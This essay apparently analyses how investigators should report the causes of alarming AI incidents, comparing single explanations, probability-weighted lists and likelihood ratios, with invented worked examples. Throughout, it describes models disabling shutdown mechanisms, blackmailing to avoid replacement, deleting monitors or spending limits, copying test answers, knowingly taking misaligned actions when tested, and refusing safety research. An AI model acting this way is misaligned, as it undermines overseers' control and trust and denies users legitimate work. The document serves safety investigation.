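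But a developer may be quite willing to stake its reputation on the explanation that its model was confused, especially if nobody outside the company can check. Requiring one explanation would then make matters worse, because the developer could leave out the evidence that the model was being evasive. Anthropic gave a single explanation that it later withdrew, and that explanation was comparatively mild. If the developer lists several hypotheses, an outside auditor can at least ask why one is still on the list and what experiment would rule it out.

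A better safeguard would be to test whether investigators can tell a misaligned model from one that made a mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes building two models that take the same harmful action, one for misaligned reasons and the other by mistake. The investigator would have to write a report that shows misalignment only in the first, and a third party would judge the report.

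The researchers tried a rough version of this exercise with two models that were supposed to pay back a friend. They prompted one to send the money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. The other paid honestly, and the researchers then edited its transcript so that the friend's address had the wrong letter throughout. The same exercise could test reports that list several explanations.

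Readers may also mistake a guessed probability for a measurement. In the earlier example of a ranked list, evasion had a 12% probability. Nobody has counted how often agents that delete monitors are evading oversight, so the investigator would have had to start from a guess. A board that doesn't realize this may decide, say, that anything under 15% needs no action. Reporting only that the agent was probably confused avoids this problem because it includes no number.

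An investigator who leaves out the probabilities and reports confusion as the only explanation is still guessing, though. She has judged evasion unlikely enough to omit, and her readers can't see how unlikely she thought it was. The objection about false precision also doesn't apply to a list of rival explanations that gives the evidence without probabilities.

### Convincing people who expect a false alarm

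When a model really is misaligned, the best reason to report a single explanation is probably that sceptics need to be persuaded. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that reasonable people will start out doubtful, because alarming behaviour so often has a harmless explanation and because sensational stories have made later warnings less credible. A board that expects a false alarm is unlikely to approve expensive measures because subversion is one of four possibilities, so somebody needs to argue that subversion is what happened.

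Suppose a board member gives subversion a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. To bring her to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the combined evidence must be 891 times as probable under subversion as under the alternatives. A single finding with a likelihood ratio of 4, like the log entry in the case of the deleted script, would bring her only to about 4%. Five such findings would multiply to 1,024 and bring her to about 91%, but only if they were independent. If all five depended on the same misleading line in a prompt, they might be little stronger than one.

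Researchers can rule out some innocent explanations before an experiment starts. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* draws on more than 20 test environments and recommends designing environments to exclude ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion. Someone investigating a real incident, however, has to deal with any ambiguity in the original instructions.

Convincing a sceptic would also require showing why the other explanations fail, which means including them. Many responses don't require the sceptic's full agreement. Short of withdrawing a model, developers can, for example, accept a less useful model in exchange for closer monitoring, or give the safety team more staff and computing power. A board might reasonably do either at odds well below 9 to 1.

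### The ten false alarms

In one of the ten cases from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, AISI found that Claude models refused to help with certain safety research, such as work on reducing self-preservation in AI. Anthropic examined similar refusals in a later model and thought the model may have mistaken the requests for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick it into breaking its rules. In another case, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one specified tool, but broke that instruction after the tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception but stopped when the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

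In one of the essay's clearest examples, models working through maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though they had been told to allow the shutdown. On closer inspection, the models seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, though the obvious explanation had been self-preservation. They stopped disabling the mechanism once the instructions told them to put the shutdown first.

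That is good evidence for confusion, because a model determined to stay running would have had the same reason to resist after the clarification as before it. It doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on that a clear order overrides. An overseer choosing a fix could still safely rely on the single explanation, because the clarification works in either case.

The blackmail example is harder to settle. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested models that had harmless business goals and could read a company's sensitive information and send emails on their own. Some models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail or other malicious acts, at least when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They often did so despite direct orders not to. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests.

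Macar and colleagues tested the self-preservation explanation on four other models, using 20 transcripts from each, all ending in blackmail. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning and had the model continue from that point 100 times. A model often restates a deleted idea, so they kept removing the idea until it stopped reappearing.

Sentences about survival had little effect on the outcome and were the easiest to eliminate, taking one to four removals. Sentences in which the model formed its plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues concluded that the sentences about survival were mostly justification after the fact.

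This weakens the self-preservation explanation but does not show that the blackmail was innocent. Removing one line from the prompt prevented most of Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail, but that line does not explain the rest. A model that writes a threat because a prompt nudged it has still written one, and it may know that its user would object. The two results also come from different models, so they may not share an explanation.

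A few of the other examples are benign only by comparison with scheming. Some Gemini models recognised that a scenario was testing for a particular misaligned action and then took that action on purpose. Kimi K2 Thinking had been copying test answers into a prompt, but stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The investigators attributed the copying to poor judgement. But the written check may also have made Kimi behave as if somebody was watching, which might have stopped a model that was knowingly cheating.

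The ten cases give some support to reporting a single explanation at the end of an investigation. In the shutdown and tool examples, one clarification removed the behaviour completely, and listing four rival explanations after that would add little. Naming one explanation early is riskier, because an investigator who had to choose on the first day might well have reported self-preservation or deceit in several of the cases. Even late in an investigation, the evidence may not all fit. The essay advises researchers to report hedged findings because some observation will probably always contradict the current hypothesis.

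### Probable cause

Aviation investigators have long faced the same choice. The US National Transportation Safety Board must determine the "probable cause" of the accidents it investigates, while the international standard, Annex 13 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), refers to "causes and/or contributing factors". Critics of the American wording object that naming a single cause hides the others. If the finding is pilot error, for example, readers may never ask why the airline had scheduled an exhausted pilot.

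Ezell and colleagues describe a classification system used in aviation to look for causes at four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, the supervision and the organisation. They propose a similar chain for AI agents, running from how developers built and trained the system, through the circumstances in which it was working, to errors in what the agent noticed, understood or decided. In the case of the deleted script, the agent's confusion would be only the last link, after the missing header and the pressure of the ten-minute target.

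Sometimes no single cause explains a model's behavior. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem.

Reporting a single cause can also lead to wrong predictions. In Aditya and Gerson's funding-email experiment, ethical concern had the largest influence on whether Kimi K2.5 disclosed the company's surveillance work, but the recipient's financial stake mattered too. The model disclosed the work in 88% of emails to the company's board and 65% of those to investors, compared with 29% to a reporter and 23% to a regulator. An overseer told only about the ethical concern might instead expect the model to be most forthcoming with people who could hold the company to account.

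The setting also mattered, though its effect was easy to miss. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the disclosure rate only from 65% to 59%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When several other motives had been removed, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%.

These are good reasons to report contributing factors, which a report with one explanation can include. An investigator can conclude that the coding agent was confused and still list the missing header and the ten-minute target. But the overseers could not tell from even a long list of factors whether the agent knew the script was a monitor, just as the factors in AISI's August report did not establish what Mythos 5 had believed.

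## The case for a ranked list with probabilities

Overseers often have to act before anyone has established what a model knew when it caused harm. The best response then depends on how likely each explanation is and what the downsides of each response would be if that explanation were true. An investigator who reports only the most likely explanation leaves out much of what overseers need to choose a response.

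### A worked example

In a second invented case, an agent that orders stock for a hospital supplier has switched off the spending limit on its own account. The investigator puts the probability at 70% that the agent misread an instruction to clear anything blocking an order and took the limit for a blockage. She gives 22% to recklessness, in which the agent knew the limit had a purpose but removed it anyway to get the order through, and 8% to subversion, in which the agent wanted to escape a control. She leaves out the catch-all hypothesis to keep the arithmetic simple.

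The supplier could patch the prompt by rewording the instruction, retrain the model and restrict its permissions, or withdraw the model. The table gives invented costs in units of $10,000, covering the work, lost service and any later damage.

| Response | Misread instruction (70%) | Recklessness (22%) | Subversion (8%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the prompt | 1 | 20 | 200 | 21.1 |
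| Retrain and restrict | 10 | 10 | 60 | 14.0 |
| Withdraw the model | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30.0 |

To get the expected cost of a response, the supplier multiplies its cost under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis and adds up the results. For the patch:

$$0.70 \times 1 + 0.22 \times 20 + 0.08 \times 200 = 0.7 + 4.4 + 16 = 21.1$$

Retraining has the lowest expected cost. A supplier that knew only the most likely hypothesis, a misread instruction, would patch the prompt, because no other fix costs less in that case. But a new prompt would leave a subversive agent in place with all its permissions, and the 8% chance that the agent is subversive accounts for 16 of the patch's expected cost of 21.1.

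The investigator could do this calculation herself and report only the recommended response. But she may not know what a week without automatic ordering would cost the supplier, and a regulator would also count the harm to other companies that use the model. If she reports the probabilities, each overseer can combine them with its own estimate of the harm.

### What a further test is worth

The weights also help overseers decide how much to spend on finding out more. Suppose a test could establish for certain whether the agent was subverting the limit. If it was, the supplier would withdraw the model at a cost of 30. If it was not, the probability of a misread instruction would rise to about 76% and that of recklessness to 24%. The patch would then cost about 5.5 on average, against 10 for retraining, so the supplier would patch the prompt. The expected cost with the test is

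$$0.92 \times 5.54 + 0.08 \times 30 \approx 5.1 + 2.4 = 7.5$$

This is 6.5 less than the 14.0 for retraining, so the supplier should pay up to $65,000 for the test. That amount has to cover both the test and any damage the agent might do before the result arrives.

The test has this value because its result would change what the supplier does. The supplier would retrain the model without the test, but would do something else after any test result. If every possible result still led to retraining, the test would be worth nothing for this decision.

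Real tests are imperfect. Suppose one detects subversion in 80% of the cases where it is present and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. An alarm would raise the probability of subversion from 8% to 41%, making the expected cost of withdrawal very slightly lower than that of retraining. No alarm would lower the probability to 1.9%, and the supplier would patch the prompt. The overall expected cost would be about 12.5, so this fairly good test is worth only 1.5, less than a quarter of the value of a perfect one.

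### How exact the weights have to be

The 8% is a judgement, and another investigator might have written 3% or 20%. The next table shows the effect of changing the probability of subversion while keeping the other two hypotheses in a ratio of 70 to 22.

| Weight of subversion | Patch | Retrain | Withdraw | Cheapest response | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 10.5 | 30 | Patch | 1.7 |
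| 3% | 11.4 | 11.5 | 30 | Patch, narrowly | 5.1 |
| 8% | 21.1 | 14.0 | 30 | Retrain | 6.5 |
| 20% | 44.4 | 20.0 | 30 | Retrain | 9.6 |
| 40% | 83.3 | 30.0 | 30 | Retrain or withdraw | 14.7 |
| 50% | 102.8 | 35.0 | 30 | Withdraw | 12.2 |

The patch is cheapest below about 3%, retraining between 3% and 40%, and withdrawal above 40%. An investigator who can't tell 8% from 15% can still give useful advice, because retraining is cheapest at both. She would have more trouble if she couldn't tell 2% from 5%, because the cheapest option changes between them. The supplier can see this from the table before asking her for a more precise figure.

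### How intelligence analysts report uncertainty

Intelligence analysts have argued for decades about whether to report one explanation or several. They have to explain what foreign governments are doing using evidence that is incomplete and sometimes deceptive. Some of their lessons may not apply to AI models, but the reporting problem is much the same.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, argue that analysts too often try to eliminate uncertainty when they should assess it. They describe two errors that result when a report doesn't give both likelihoods and consequences. One is "consequence neglect", in which people focus on what is likely and overlook an unlikely event that would do great damage, as when a supplier patches the prompt because a misread instruction is the most likely explanation. The other is "probability neglect", in which people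 focus on the damage and overlook how unlikely it is. A board would make this error if it withdrew a model as soon as it read the word "subversion".

Friedman and Zeckhauser examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates written between 1964 and 1994. US agencies prepare these formal assessments for policymakers. In 53% of them, the analysts discussed a single possibility without explaining any alternatives. Only 4% contained any numerical indication of probability, even counting phrases such as "close to even". *The Deepening Crisis in the USSR*, from 1990, was the only estimate that gave numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes. It set out four scenarios for the coming year, with a few lines of explanation and a rough probability for each.

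The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes was more typical. It opened with 42 paragraphs supporting the judgement that Iraq was continuing those programmes, followed by a two-paragraph box of dissent. It gave no probability for the main judgement. Policymakers already knew how dangerous an Iraqi nuclear weapon would be, but they lacked a sense of how likely it was that Iraq was pursuing one.

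Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn against ranking hypotheses by credibility and then attending only to those at the top, as a well-known training text tells analysts to do. For the hospital supplier, that procedure could remove subversion, the hypothesis that matters most to the choice. A ranked list is useful for making the choice only if the investigator keeps the least credible hypotheses too.

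### The odds that bin Laden was in the compound

In spring 2011, US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on published accounts of the estimates President Obama heard. The head of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%, and the agency's deputy director of intelligence put it at 60%. Most people said about 80%, but some went as low as 40% or even 30%. Obama reportedly complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion".

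According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, he settled on about 50/50. A week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation", according to a transcript published by the public radio station WUSF (2014). *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that he ever concluded the odds were even, and quotes his complaint that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the president's advisers should have combined their estimates before they briefed him. If estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seem equally credible, their average is 69%, well above even odds. Some may deserve less weight. The team leader may have been too attached to his or her own work, and the lowest estimate came from a "Red Team" told to doubt the evidence. The advisers could adjust for this better than the president could.

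They also argue that, for choosing between actions, a range of probabilities is equivalent to a single figure. For example, if the probability of subversion is equally likely to be 2% or 14%, every response in the supplier's table has the same expected cost as it would at 8%.

Averaging analysts' estimates goes wrong if they have seen different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and goes up to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40%. If each had known what the other knew, both would have gone higher. If the two findings are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84%. The same problem could arise if one investigator had read a model's chain of thought and another had run the resampling experiments.

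Disagreements about probability are easy to miss when a report gives only one explanation. Two investigators might both conclude that the ordering agent misread its instruction, even though one puts the probability of subversion at 2% and the other at 14%. The supplier should patch the prompt if the figure is 2%, but retrain the agent if it is 14%. If the investigators write down their probabilities, they can find out whether they disagree about the evidence or the priors. Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October 2026 about why newer models were more careful than Mythos 5, but neither gave a probability, so readers can't tell how large the disagreement was.

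A single averaged figure would hide the disagreement again, so Friedman and Zeckhauser propose reporting a second quantity, "responsiveness", meaning how much the estimate might change if the analysts gathered more information. Their invented examples all start from a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound. In one, the analysts have exhausted their sources and expect their estimate to be between 60% and 80% in a month. Waiting is worth much more in another, where they have a 35% chance of confirming within the month that he is there, a 15% chance of ruling it out and a 50% chance of learning nothing.

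An investigator's possible future estimates must average out to her present one, which is 70% here. If she expects her probability of subversion to rise next week, she should raise it today.

Telling an overseer how responsive an estimate is to new information is more useful than the usual statement that an investigator has "moderate confidence". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) point out in *Analytic Confidence* that such phrases can refer to the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion or the responsiveness of the estimate, and that these can vary independently.

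### Keeping score and keeping track

Supervisors can check numerical probabilities for calibration when the truth later emerges, but some scoring methods reward overclaiming. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* shows this for two methods, using the example of an analyst who gives Syria's president a 60% chance of surviving the year in power. If she earns a point for each correct prediction, she should simply predict survival, for an expected score of 0.6. If she instead earns the probability she gave to the actual outcome, her expected score is 0.52 if she honestly reports 60% and 0.6 if she claims to be certain he will survive.

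Statisticians avoid this with measures such as the Brier score, where the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Her expected penalty is 0.24 if she reports her honest 60% and 0.40 if she claims certainty.

*Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser) criticises the US intelligence community for not systematically scoring its estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) has since analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, though Friedman thinks the problem can be fixed. AI investigators may well be overconfident too. If they recorded probabilities for their explanations, somebody could at least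 check for overconfidence and correct for it.

An investigator may never learn a model's true motive, but she can still score the predictions she draws from her hypotheses. If she gives a 75% probability that the ordering agent will leave the spending limit alone once the supplier rewords the instruction, anyone with a copy of the system can test this prediction within days.

Misstated small probabilities are hard to detect. An investigator who wanted to keep the ordering agent in service with a new prompt would only have to write 3% for subversion instead of 8%. Her supervisors might need a hundred or more resolved cases to show that explanations she rated at 3% were correct 8% of the time.

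Probabilities also let readers follow an investigation. In September, when Anthropic withdrew its July explanation of the Mythos 5 attacks, readers learned that the company had changed its mind, but not how sure it had been before or after. If it had put the probability that the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation at 80% in July and 15% in September (both figures are invented), readers could have seen how much the experiments had changed the investigators' view.

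Evidence can also build up over several incidents if nobody discards the unlikely hypotheses. Suppose a second incident involving the ordering agent produces evidence that is four times as probable under subversion as under the other explanations. The probability of subversion rises from 8% to 26%. A third incident with equally strong, independent evidence raises it to 58%, past the point where the supplier should withdraw the model. This assumes that the agent's motive is the same throughout. If the first two investigators had each reported only a misread instruction, the third would have had no earlier probability to update.

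Friedman and Zeckhauser tell a similar story about Pearl Harbor. In 1941, the US ambassador in Tokyo passed on a warning that Japan planned to attack Hawaii. The Navy traced it to the Peruvian ambassador's chef, judged the source unreliable and forgot about it. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that nobody should have based a strategic warning on the chef's word. But officials who throw out each unreliable report separately will never notice that several independent ones agree.

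### The US standard

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, requires something close to a ranked list. Its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is large or an improbable event could have a high impact. Analysts should also name the indicators that would change the likelihood of each alternative, and explain how their judgement differs from previously published analysis. The directive still asks for a clear main message at the start, so an agency can name a leading explanation and give the alternatives as well.

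The rule dates to the failures described above. According to the National Intelligence University, the September 11 attacks and the 2002 Iraq estimate led Congress to pass a 2004 law demanding better statements of uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

Analysts who express a likelihood must choose from seven standard terms, each with a percentage range:

| Term | Range |
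|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive also forbids analysts to combine a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

The standard terms would sometimes be precise enough for the hospital supplier. "Very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, and retraining is the cheapest response across that range. "Almost no chance" would be less helpful, because the supplier should patch the prompt at 1% and retrain at 5%. "Unlikely" has the same problem, because it includes the 40% point at which withdrawal becomes cheapest. Friedman and Zeckhauser ask why an analyst who has to estimate a number to pick the right word shouldn't report the number.

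Many analysts don't use the scale. A former practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used it, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. Attempts to introduce numbers long predate the directive. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its major product lines in January 1976, according to a history published by the CIA. A requirement to weight the explanations in reports on AI models could meet the same resistance.

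### Consulting the cautious hypotheses

Expected loss is an average weighted by probability, so it is only as accurate as the probabilities. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the same information more cautiously, in a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's proposed action if it is too likely to cause harm. Their hypotheses are theories of how the world works, but the reasoning also applies to explanations of a model's behaviour.

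Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions of harm, the majority can outvote the one who is right. If it instead adopts the highest prediction, the true probability of harm can't be higher than that. But then one alarmist could veto everything, so they consult only theories with enough posterior weight to be plausible.

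They rank the theories by weight and choose a cut-off, α, between 0 and 1. A theory qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory above it. In the supplier's case, a misread instruction always qualifies because it ranks first. Recklessness has 0.22 of a combined 0.92, a share of 0.24, and subversion has 0.08 of a combined 1, a share of 0.08. With α at 0.1, the supplier would consult the first two theories and ignore subversion. With α at 0.05, it would consult all three.

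Suppose the chance that the agent does serious harm in the month after a patch is 1% if it misread the instruction, 10% if it was reckless and 60% if it was subversive. The weighted average is 7.7%. The cautious estimate is 10% when α is 0.1 and 60% when α is 0.05.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the cautious estimate is a real upper bound under certain conditions. In simplified notation,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\tau \in T_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

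where $T_\alpha$ is the set of theories that qualify. The bound holds at every point in time with a probability of at least 1 − δ, as long as α is smaller than δ multiplied by the prior of the true theory. The proof works because evidence generated by the true theory is unlikely to drive that theory's weight far below its starting point, so a low enough cut-off will probably keep it in the set.

The conditions are demanding. If the true hypothesis had a prior of 10% and the supplier wanted the bound to hold with 95% probability, α would have to be below 0.005, a value so low that it would let in almost any hypothesis. The true hypothesis must also be among those given a prior. A catch-all entry doesn't help much, because an unspecified hypothesis makes no definite prediction of harm.

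They also prove a simpler result for data drawn independently from the same unchanging source. After enough data, it is sufficient to consult only the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. The products for the ordering agent are 0.007 for a misread instruction, 0.022 for recklessness and 0.048 for subversion, so the supplier would use subversion's 60%. An investigation of a few incidents is unlikely to have enough data for this result to apply.

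Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and an option exploded if its reward was too high. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. With intermediate values of α, it gave similar results to a guardrail that used the ordinary weighted average. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an unsolved problem.

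Friedman and Zeckhauser disagree. They want analysts to report the average and leave caution to the decision-maker. They say it is a mistake to adjust a probability because the outcome would be bad, since risk aversion should apply to outcomes rather than to probabilities. Their division of labour seems better for a report on a model. An investigator who raises 8% to 20% because subversion is frightening counts the danger twice if the supplier has already included it in the costs. Overseers who distrust the weights can still apply the cautious rule, as long as the report includes the unlikely hypotheses.

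Bengio's later work gives the average a larger role. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without goals of its own. One part generates theories and weights them by how well they fit the data and how simple they are. Another answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. If two explanations fit equally well and only one predicts harm, the system should report the averaged probability of harm rather than pick one explanation arbitrarily. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and reject the action if that probability is too high.

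*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement called epistemic caution, under which the system should not be confident where the evidence does not justify it. For example, it should not put a claim above 95% when the correct posterior is below 90%. A predictor like this could one day supply the probabilities for reports on other models. For now, the proposal sets requirements for key parts of the system but is not a finished design, and its safety proof does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by missing data. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, notes that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory and fear it may arrive too late. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends backing up the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

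### Guessed costs and small chances of catastrophe

The costs in the supplier's table are guesses, and the choice between patching and retraining depends on them. If leaving a subversive agent in place cost 100 instead of 200, the expected cost of the patch would fall to 13.1, slightly below that of retraining. The patch has the lower expected cost whenever that figure is below about 111.

But wrongly patching the prompt is a more serious error than wrongly retraining. Retraining wastes 0.9 if the true cost of a subversive agent is 100, while patching loses 23.1 if the true cost is 400. Retraining is therefore the safer choice for a supplier that isn't sure. The supplier is guessing this cost even if it doesn't write the guess down. If it accepts the weights and the other costs and still patches the prompt, it is acting as though a subversive agent would cost less than 111.

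Catastrophic costs are a harder problem. Suppose the ordering agent controlled something far more dangerous than stock, so that the costs under subversion were fifty times higher, at 10,000 after a patch and 3,000 after retraining. The overseers should then withdraw the model whenever the probability of subversion exceeds about 0.7%. Few investigators could honestly assign a probability lower than that after an alarming incident, so nearly every such incident would end in withdrawal, and how the other 99% was divided among the remaining explanations would hardly affect the decision.

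If the stakes really are that high, the explanation with the small weight should dominate the decision, and the investigator should spend her time on it. Friedman and Zeckhauser make this point about the Cold War, when US estimates regularly called a Soviet attack unlikely. A yearly risk of 1% would have justified very different policies from a risk of one in ten thousand, but the estimates did little to show which was closer. Higher stakes also make tests more valuable. If the losses under subversion were fifty times higher, a perfect test for subversion would be worth 22.5 at a weight of 8%, up from 6.5, because it would usually save the overseers from withdrawing a harmless model.

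Overseers should also check whether withdrawing the model is safe. The fixed loss of 30 is correct only if whatever replaces the model is harmless. If the replacement is another model with a 1% chance of being subversive, overseers who would withdraw the first model at 0.7% would have to withdraw the replacement too.

These replies don't help an investigator who has no good way to tell 1% from 0.01%. In the original example the important thresholds were 3% and 40%, and an investigator could often judge roughly whether the weight was above or below each one. When the decision depends on a fraction of a percent, a guessed weight can determine the outcome almost by itself, and the overseers need to know that it was a guess.

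## The case for listing rival explanations and the evidence, without probabilities

An investigator who can't tell a 1% chance of subversion from a 0.01% chance could leave out the figure, list the explanations that fit, set out the evidence for and against each, and let the overseers judge. Some scientists favour this approach because it stops investigators settling on one explanation too early. Forensic scientists use a version of it to keep experts from answering questions that belong to the court. Some designers of decision-support software think people decide better from evidence than from recommendations.

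### Keeping several hypotheses alive

The geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890) that a scientist grows fond of his first explanation, lingers over the facts that fit it and neglects those that don't. Chamberlin's remedy was for the scientist to become "the parent of a family of hypotheses", developing every reasonable explanation so that he wouldn't grow attached to just one.

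Chamberlin also thought the method was better at finding combined causes. Geologists had variously attributed the basins of the Great Lakes to rivers, glaciers and a sagging of the earth's crust. He believed that all three had helped form them, and that only someone who considered all three would ask how much each had contributed. He recommended the same habit for judging other people's motives, and withholding judgement when there was too little evidence.

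*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) turned this into a procedure. The scientist lists the alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment that will rule out at least one of them whatever the result, runs it, and repeats the process with those that remain. For example, chemists wanted to know whether the bonds in a benzene ring alternate or are all equivalent. If they alternate, there should be five different compounds with two of the ring's hydrogen atoms replaced, and if they are equivalent, three. There are three, so the chemists could conclude that the bonds are equivalent without using probabilities. Platt thought that many sciences put too much effort into measurement and ruled out too few hypotheses.

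The hospital supplier could run similar tests on its ordering agent, which switched off its own spending limit. If the agent misread its instruction, it should leave the limit alone once the supplier rewords the instruction. If it was reckless, it should switch the limit off again whenever the limit blocks an order. If it was subversive, it might switch the limit off even when no order is waiting. The supplier could use a report listing the three hypotheses and these predictions to decide what to test next.

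Experiments on models are rarely as decisive as the one on benzene, because they usually change only how often a model does something. When Aditya and Gerson removed DeepSeek R1's references to its earlier self, for instance, the model concealed the tampering less often but did not stop. That supports one hypothesis without excluding the others. Davis (2006), in *Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?*, also records severe criticism of the history and philosophy in Platt's account of science, and of the way he idealised certain fields.

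Chamberlin and Platt were also giving advice on how to investigate, not how to report. Chamberlin himself warned that words can express only one line of thought at a time, and that people in charge of an enterprise may waver between policies when they would do better to stick to a slightly worse one. An overseer could reasonably want an investigator to use Chamberlin's method and then give a conclusion.

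The method also does not rule out weights. Elliott and Brook (2007), in *Revisiting Chamberlin*, consider the method particularly relevant to model selection, in which statisticians compare several statistical models on the same data.

### Reporting only the strength of the evidence

Forensic scientists have a more principled reason for leaving probabilities out. In its 2015 guideline for evaluative reports, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) tells experts to consider how probable their findings are under at least two competing accounts, usually the prosecution's and the defence's, but not to say how probable the accounts themselves are. The expert reports a likelihood ratio as a number, in words, or both. In the guideline's example scale, a ratio between 2 and 10 is "weak support" and one between 1,000 and 10,000 is "strong support".

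The Netherlands Forensic Institute has worked this way since 2010. SWGDAM (2025), a group of DNA experts from the United States and Canada, has its own guidelines for reporting likelihood ratios.

In *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer for lawyers, Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) explain the reasoning with a simplified real case. A burglar smashed a phone shop's window with a hammer, and police found glass on a suspect's clothes. The expert reported that the glass findings were about 2,000 times more probable if the suspect broke the window than if he had nothing to do with it. She did not say that he very probably broke it, because that also depends on a witness's description and the suspect's story about a pub fight nearby, which the court has to assess. An expert who included these in her own prior would go beyond her expertise, and the court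 might then count the same evidence twice.

Suppose the investigator of the ordering agent considers only two hypotheses, a misread instruction and subversion, and finds the evidence 30 times more probable under subversion. The supplier's operations manager has worked with the agent for a year and gives subversion a prior of 1%. Its head of security gives it 20%. Each of them multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

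$$\text{manager: } \frac{1}{99} \times 30 \approx 0.30 \qquad \text{head of security: } \frac{20}{80} \times 30 = 7.5$$

These odds correspond to posterior probabilities of 23% and 88%. With the costs used earlier, withdrawal is the cheapest response above 40%, so the manager should retrain the agent and the head of security should withdraw it. As with the deleted script, the only disagreement they have to resolve is about the prior.

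The approach is harder to apply with three hypotheses. Suppose a piece of evidence has a probability of 5% if the agent misread its instruction, 50% if it was reckless and 60% if it was subversive. The likelihood ratio for subversion is 12 against a misread instruction but only 1.2 against recklessness. To give a single ratio for subversion against everything else, the investigator would have to average the 5% and the 50%, weighting them by how likely she considers those two explanations relative to each other. The ratio is about 3.8 if she weights them 70 to 22 and about 2.2 if she weights them equally. The priors she meant to leave out would then be hidden inside the ratio. She can avoid this by reporting the probability of the evidence under each of the three hypotheses.

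A bare list of explanations would not meet the forensic standard. ENFSI allows experts to offer a range of possible explanations in an investigative report, but does not count that as an evaluation of the evidence. Overseers who read "The deletion could be due to confusion, a shortcut or evasion" cannot tell which explanation the evidence favours, or how strongly.

### When the overseer knows less than the investigator

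A court can supply a prior because it has heard the rest of the case, but a company board investigating a model may not have comparable information. The investigator usually knows more than the board about the best guides to the prior: how often similar models have evaded controls, what their training rewarded and what earlier incidents turned out to be.

The forensic guideline itself gives a reason to help the board more. Champod and colleagues point out that a layperson can't know what three particles of gunshot residue on a suspect's hand mean, since the suspect might have picked them up in a police car. Experts must explain such findings so that the court doesn't rely on uninformed intuition. A board left to guess how often models subvert their controls would also be relying on uninformed intuition.

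Sometimes the overseer knows more than the investigator, as when a regulator has confidential incident reports from several developers. An investigator who works for the developer also has an interest in choosing a low prior. Leaving the prior to the reader therefore makes most sense when the reader is a regulator or an outside auditor, and least when it is a board with little technical knowledge. For a board, the investigator could report her own prior and the base rates she knows of, keeping both separate from the likelihood ratio so that an auditor can replace them.

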